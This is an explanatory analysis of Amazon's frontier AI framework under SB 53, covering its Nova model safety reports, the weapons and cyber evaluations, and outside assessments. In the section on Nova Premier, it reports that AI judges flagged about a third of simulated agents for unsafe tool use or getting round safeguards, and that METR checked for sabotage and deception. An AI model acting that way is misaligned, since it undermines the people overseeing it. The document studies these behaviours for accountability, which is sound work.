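Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53, alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Having two documents makes it easier to tell which promises the company means to be legally binding. Anthropic has also argued that the law should explicitly forbid labs from lying about compliance with their frameworks or punishing employees who raise concerns about violations.

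If Amazon is a large frontier developer and the 2025 text is its frontier AI framework under SB 53, then promises it made voluntarily became enforceable on 1 January 2026. They include the commitment not to deploy a model over a threshold without safeguards, and perhaps much smaller ones. The security appendix states that employees must re-authenticate at least once a day and that Amazon keeps records of access to its data centres for at least ten years. It would be odd for the attorney general to sue over a lapse in either, but a company lawyer would still have good reason to want a shorter document containing only what the law requires.

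The public could lose from such a split. A company can put modest promises in the binding document and keep ambitious ones in the voluntary policy, which it can then weaken without giving the justification SB 53 requires for a material change to a framework. The Future of Life Institute has already made a complaint of this sort about Anthropic's voluntary policy, recommending in July that the company reverse a change it had made in version 3.0.

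## Amazon's published model tests and outside assessments

Amazon staff have written at least two detailed reports on tests under the framework, covering Nova Premier (July 2025) and Nova 2.0 Lite (January 2026). They judged both models below all three Critical Capability Thresholds and safe to release. The published evidence supports that judgement better for cyber operations and AI research than for weapons, where Amazon gives the least detail about its most important study.

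### Nova Premier

Nemesys Insights, the firm that reviewed Amazon's weapons tests, gave Nova Premier 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering an agent. The model refused 17% outright, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 78 directly. Experts had marked 44 of those as prompts it should definitely not answer. Krishna and colleagues report this as a 61% false-negative rate, presumably the share of forbidden prompts that the model answered. Three specialists gave the direct answers an average of 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats.

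This did not put Nova Premier over the threshold, which depends on whether a beginner could build and use a weapon. But the model did not reliably refuse the questions where refusal mattered most.

Testers normally run a maximal capability evaluation before adding guardrails, but some were active when Nova Premier was tested. In one hacking challenge, a content filter cut the model off before it wrote its exploit. When the model outlined an attack on a cryptographic puzzle but didn't finish it, Krishna and colleagues attributed this more to cautious training than to a lack of skill. If they are right, the low scores understate what the model could do for an attacker who got past that training. METR, which reviewed the AI research tests, saw no signs of sabotage or deception in Amazon's simulated research scenarios, but it noted that filters had been active and recommended repeating some tests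 without them.

Those scenarios came from 100 rounds of simulation, in which copies of the model cooperated or competed on a research goal while other AI models judged their behaviour. The judges flagged 32.2% of the Nova Premier agents for conduct such as using tools unsafely or getting round safeguards, compared with 17.4% for the older Nova Pro. Krishna and colleagues state that none of this behaviour crossed a threshold. However, the 2025 text has no threshold for a model that gets round safeguards, so it is hard to see how such behaviour could have crossed one.

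### Nova 2.0 Lite

For the second report, Krishna and colleagues repeated the earlier benchmarks and added a virology test. The table gives the percentage of questions or challenges that each model got right.

| Test | Task | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP, chemistry | The same, for chemistry | 63 | 66 | 71 |
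| ProtocolQA | Choose the fix for an error in a laboratory procedure | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| BioLP-bench | Find and correct mistakes in laboratory protocols, in the model's own words | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshoot complex virology procedures | 15 | 30 | 29 |
| Cybench, unguided | Solve forty hacking challenges alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Cybench, guided | The same challenges with step-by-step guidance | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

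Nova 2.0 Lite was roughly level with Nova Premier in biology and ahead of it in chemistry and hacking.

### The weapons uplift study

Nemesys also ran a much larger study for Nova 2.0 Lite, with nearly 800 participants. It concluded that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold but found "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons. Help from the model improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and adding monitoring for the relevant topics.

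That response counts in Amazon's favour. Amazon promises in its framework to apply further safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, and here it added them to a model it judged to be below one. But Krishna and colleagues report no retest, so it is unclear how much of the uplift the new filters removed.

Their conclusion that the model does not enable "material uplift" for weaponisation also seems in tension with Nemesys's finding of meaningful uplift in one of the four domains. Both can be true if participants planned better attacks but still could not reliably have built and used a weapon. Amazon has never defined "material" numerically, so readers can't tell how close the radiological result came to that threshold.

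The report gives few details about how Nemesys ran the study. Krishna and colleagues call it an uplift study in one sentence and a red-teaming exercise in the next. The word "uplift" suggests that a comparison group worked without the model, but they do not describe one, and they give no tasks, scores or margins of error. They disclosed more about the 120 prompts for Nova Premier than about this far larger study.

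Eight hundred people is a large sample for a study of this kind, but it may still be too small. If Nemesys divided them evenly among the four kinds of weapon, and then between people with and without the model, each group would have 100 members. If five people succeeded without the model and ten with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +12 percentage points, so the study could not distinguish a doubling of the success rate from no effect.

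### Why the virology score does not settle the question

Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while expert virologists with internet access average 22.1%. Outscoring experts on this test does not necessarily mean that the model can give expert-level instruction or that it has crossed the CBRN threshold.

That inference fails because the threshold concerns what a beginner can do with the advice, while the virology test mostly measures the quality of the advice. A beginner who receives a correct answer still has to carry it out in the lab, obtain the materials, make enough of the agent and find a way to spread it. The model also got 71% of the test wrong, and a beginner would struggle to tell which answers are wrong. The experts' low average reflects the difficulty of the questions, so a seven-point lead doesn't make the model a better laboratory adviser than a virologist.

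Still, the 29% score should worry Amazon somewhat, because Amazon can't argue that the model lacked the knowledge to help, as it could have if the score were close to zero. The score may also understate what the model knows if refusals counted as wrong answers.

Amazon's judgement on biological weapons therefore rests mainly on Nemesys's study. To check it, a reader would need to know:

- how many people worked on each kind of weapon, what training they had, and how many of them used the model;
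- what the others could use, and in particular whether they had a rival's AI model;
- how Nemesys graded the work, and how large the differences were;
- whether the participants' version of the model had its refusals and filters switched on;
- what result would have counted as crossing the threshold, and whether Nemesys and Amazon settled this beforehand.

Krishna and colleagues write that the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons confirm "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", which suggests that participants used the model with its filters on. If so, Nemesys measured how well the safeguards worked, and the model without them could be more dangerous than the result implies.

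Amazon has good reason to keep the tasks secret, because a detailed list could help an attacker. That reason doesn't apply to the group sizes or the filter settings, since disclosing them wouldn't show anyone how to build a weapon.

### Cyber operations and AI research

On Cybench, Nova 2.0 Lite solved four of the forty challenges alone and six with guidance. Each of its two predecessors solved one alone and three with guidance. Krishna and colleagues call this a 7.5% improvement, meaning 7.5 percentage points. The number of unguided solutions quadrupled, but from a base of one, and the gains came mostly on challenges that Cybench rates as easy or very easy.

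The model was better at finding weaknesses than at exploiting them. In one challenge it found the flaw in a program and mapped the relevant memory, but never produced a working exploit. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this pattern "naturally" suits the model to education and defence, but a simpler explanation is that it wasn't good enough to finish the attack.

Testers also connected Nova 2.0 Lite to Hack The Box, a training service where users practice breaking into realistic networks. They let it work alone, gave it extra context where it failed, and then used it as an assistant to a human tester. They saw marginal improvement in cloud security testing and no material uplift in finding and exploiting new, high-value vulnerabilities. For comparison, the Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's Mythos finding thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits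 without human guidance, sometimes for under $50 a run. Nova 2.0 Lite was far below that level, so Amazon's conclusion on cyber operations looks sound even without full details of the tests.

In its answers for Stanford's transparency index, Amazon reported that Nova Premier scored about 80% on a "proprietary" capture-the-flag benchmark, according to Stanford CRFM. The second report gives much lower scores on Cybench, 2.5% unguided (one challenge in forty) and 7.5% guided. An 80% score on a hard hacking benchmark would raise very different questions about the model than a 2.5% score. The two figures may come from different tests, or one may be a mistake, but the first report describes its forty challenges as publicly released and mentions no separate proprietary set.

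Amazon tested Nova 2.0 Lite's ability to do AI research with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. The model's mistakes show that it is far from replacing a laboratory's researchers. When asked to repair a model with damaged components, it tried to copy in replacement weights of the wrong dimensions. On another task, it kept redesigning a language model and overlooked the need to train it. It did speed up a training program by trial and error.

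METR agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research and development. It relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to help it rule out that testers had badly underestimated the model, and to put an upper limit on the delay between internal use and public release. The information about the delay is welcome because the 2025 text has no rule on internal use.

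Krishna and colleagues overstate what this review established. They write that external reviewers "concur that the model is safe for public release", but METR's printed statement covers only the threshold for AI research, and Nemesys covered CBRN weapons. Krishna and colleagues name no outside reviewer for the cyber tests.

### Ergo

Amazon's next reports may matter more, since its models are improving quickly. The promise to publish safety reports on later Nova models does not cover the open-weights model Ergo, which comes from a different group, Amazon Frontier Model Research. But Amazon calls Ergo a frontier model, so the framework's promise to publish safety information at launch should apply.

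Amazon's announcement leads with Ergo's coding scores, speed and cost. News searches in December 2026 found no safety report on Ergo comparable to the two on Nova. Amazon also distributes Ergo through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with a model card that would be a likely place for safety results.

The January tests cannot replace new tests of Ergo. Nova 2.0 Lite often needed a person to guide it through a hacking challenge, whereas Amazon advertises Ergo as able to carry out long tasks autonomously and check its own work. Ergo also scored 65.4% on one of Amazon's internal software engineering tests, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 55.3%. Writing software and attacking it require enough of the same skills that Ergo needs its own cyber evaluation, though being good at one does not prove being good at the other. Ergo looks less worrying for automated AI research, scoring 24.5 on the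 machine-learning benchmark FrontierML against 53.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues, who work at or with the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment.

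| Part of the assessment | Amazon | Median | Highest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 11% | 16% | 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 23% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 22% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% |

Amazon's overall score equals the median. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%.

Amazon's weakest area was identifying risks. It scored 0% for explaining why its framework excludes some risks and 25% for covering the risks that researchers have already described. Google DeepMind, whose framework also covers harmful manipulation, scored 75% for coverage. Amazon had the highest score of the twelve for looking for unknown risks, because it indicated that red teaming might reveal new ones, and tied for the highest on measurable thresholds. Both scores were still low, at 10% and 25%.

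Stelling and colleagues presumably scored the February 2025 version of Amazon's framework, since no later one is known. They finished before Anthropic published version 3 of its policy in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so Amazon's current score may differ.

The assessment acknowledges the limits of its method. The standard is aspirational, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that Amazon manages only 18% of its risks. Scoring involves judgement, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The assessment covered only the frameworks, not what companies do in practice, so the Nemesys study and METR's review did not count towards Amazon's score.

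Their criteria measure whether a process exists, not its quality, so a company can earn marks for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. This matters for Amazon because its threshold for AI research requires full automation.

### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford CRFM's December 2025 index scores companies on what they disclose about their main model, which for Amazon is Nova Premier. Each indicator is worth one point or zero. Amazon scored seven out of twelve on the indicators that run from the list of risks to the thresholds.

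Amazon earned points for describing its mitigations, its measures against theft of the weights and its thresholds. It lost points for not releasing material that outsiders would need to check its work, such as code or prompts for repeating its risk tests and results from before and after it added safeguards. It listed Nemesys and METR as outside evaluators and said that it paid them, but did not disclose the terms, so readers cannot tell whether Nemesys would have been free to publish an unfavourable result.

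Other answers in the index suggest that independent checking is difficult. Amazon said it did not coordinate evaluations with any government body or AI safety institute. Participants in its programme of rewards for reporting vulnerabilities must agree not to share their findings with any third party. Amazon has not disclosed whether it would take legal action against researchers who test its models in good faith.

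Amazon also disclosed that internal and external customers used Nova Premier in a private beta for four to five weeks before its general release, and that it ran some evaluations after the beta. If a private beta counts as deployment under the 2025 text, this timing may conflict with Amazon's promise to test before it deploys. SB 53 does not count access given mainly to evaluate a model as deployment, and Amazon described the beta as having that purpose.

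The index has its own weaknesses as a guide to safety. Developers earn points for candour, so a dangerous model with thorough documentation could score well. Amazon gained a point for admitting that it did not work with governments on evaluations. It lost the point for risk results because it gave no figures on fairness, robustness or privacy, although it had published figures on weapons.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

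The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index grades nine companies, but not Amazon. The institute chose them based on model performance on a public leaderboard in April, evidence of continued investment in frontier AI, and a wish to include North America, Europe and Asia. Amazon's absence is therefore not a judgment of its safety practices. The institute says it relies mostly on public information and cannot verify what companies claim, so a grade would not have settled the doubts about the Nemesys study.

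For each part of the index, the institute gave its expert graders the relevant provisions of SB 53 and similar state laws for reference. The index excluded Amazon, so the graders did not make this comparison for the company. Stanford's index came out before SB 53 took effect, and Stelling and colleagues did not design their criteria around the law, so neither score measures whether Amazon complies with it.
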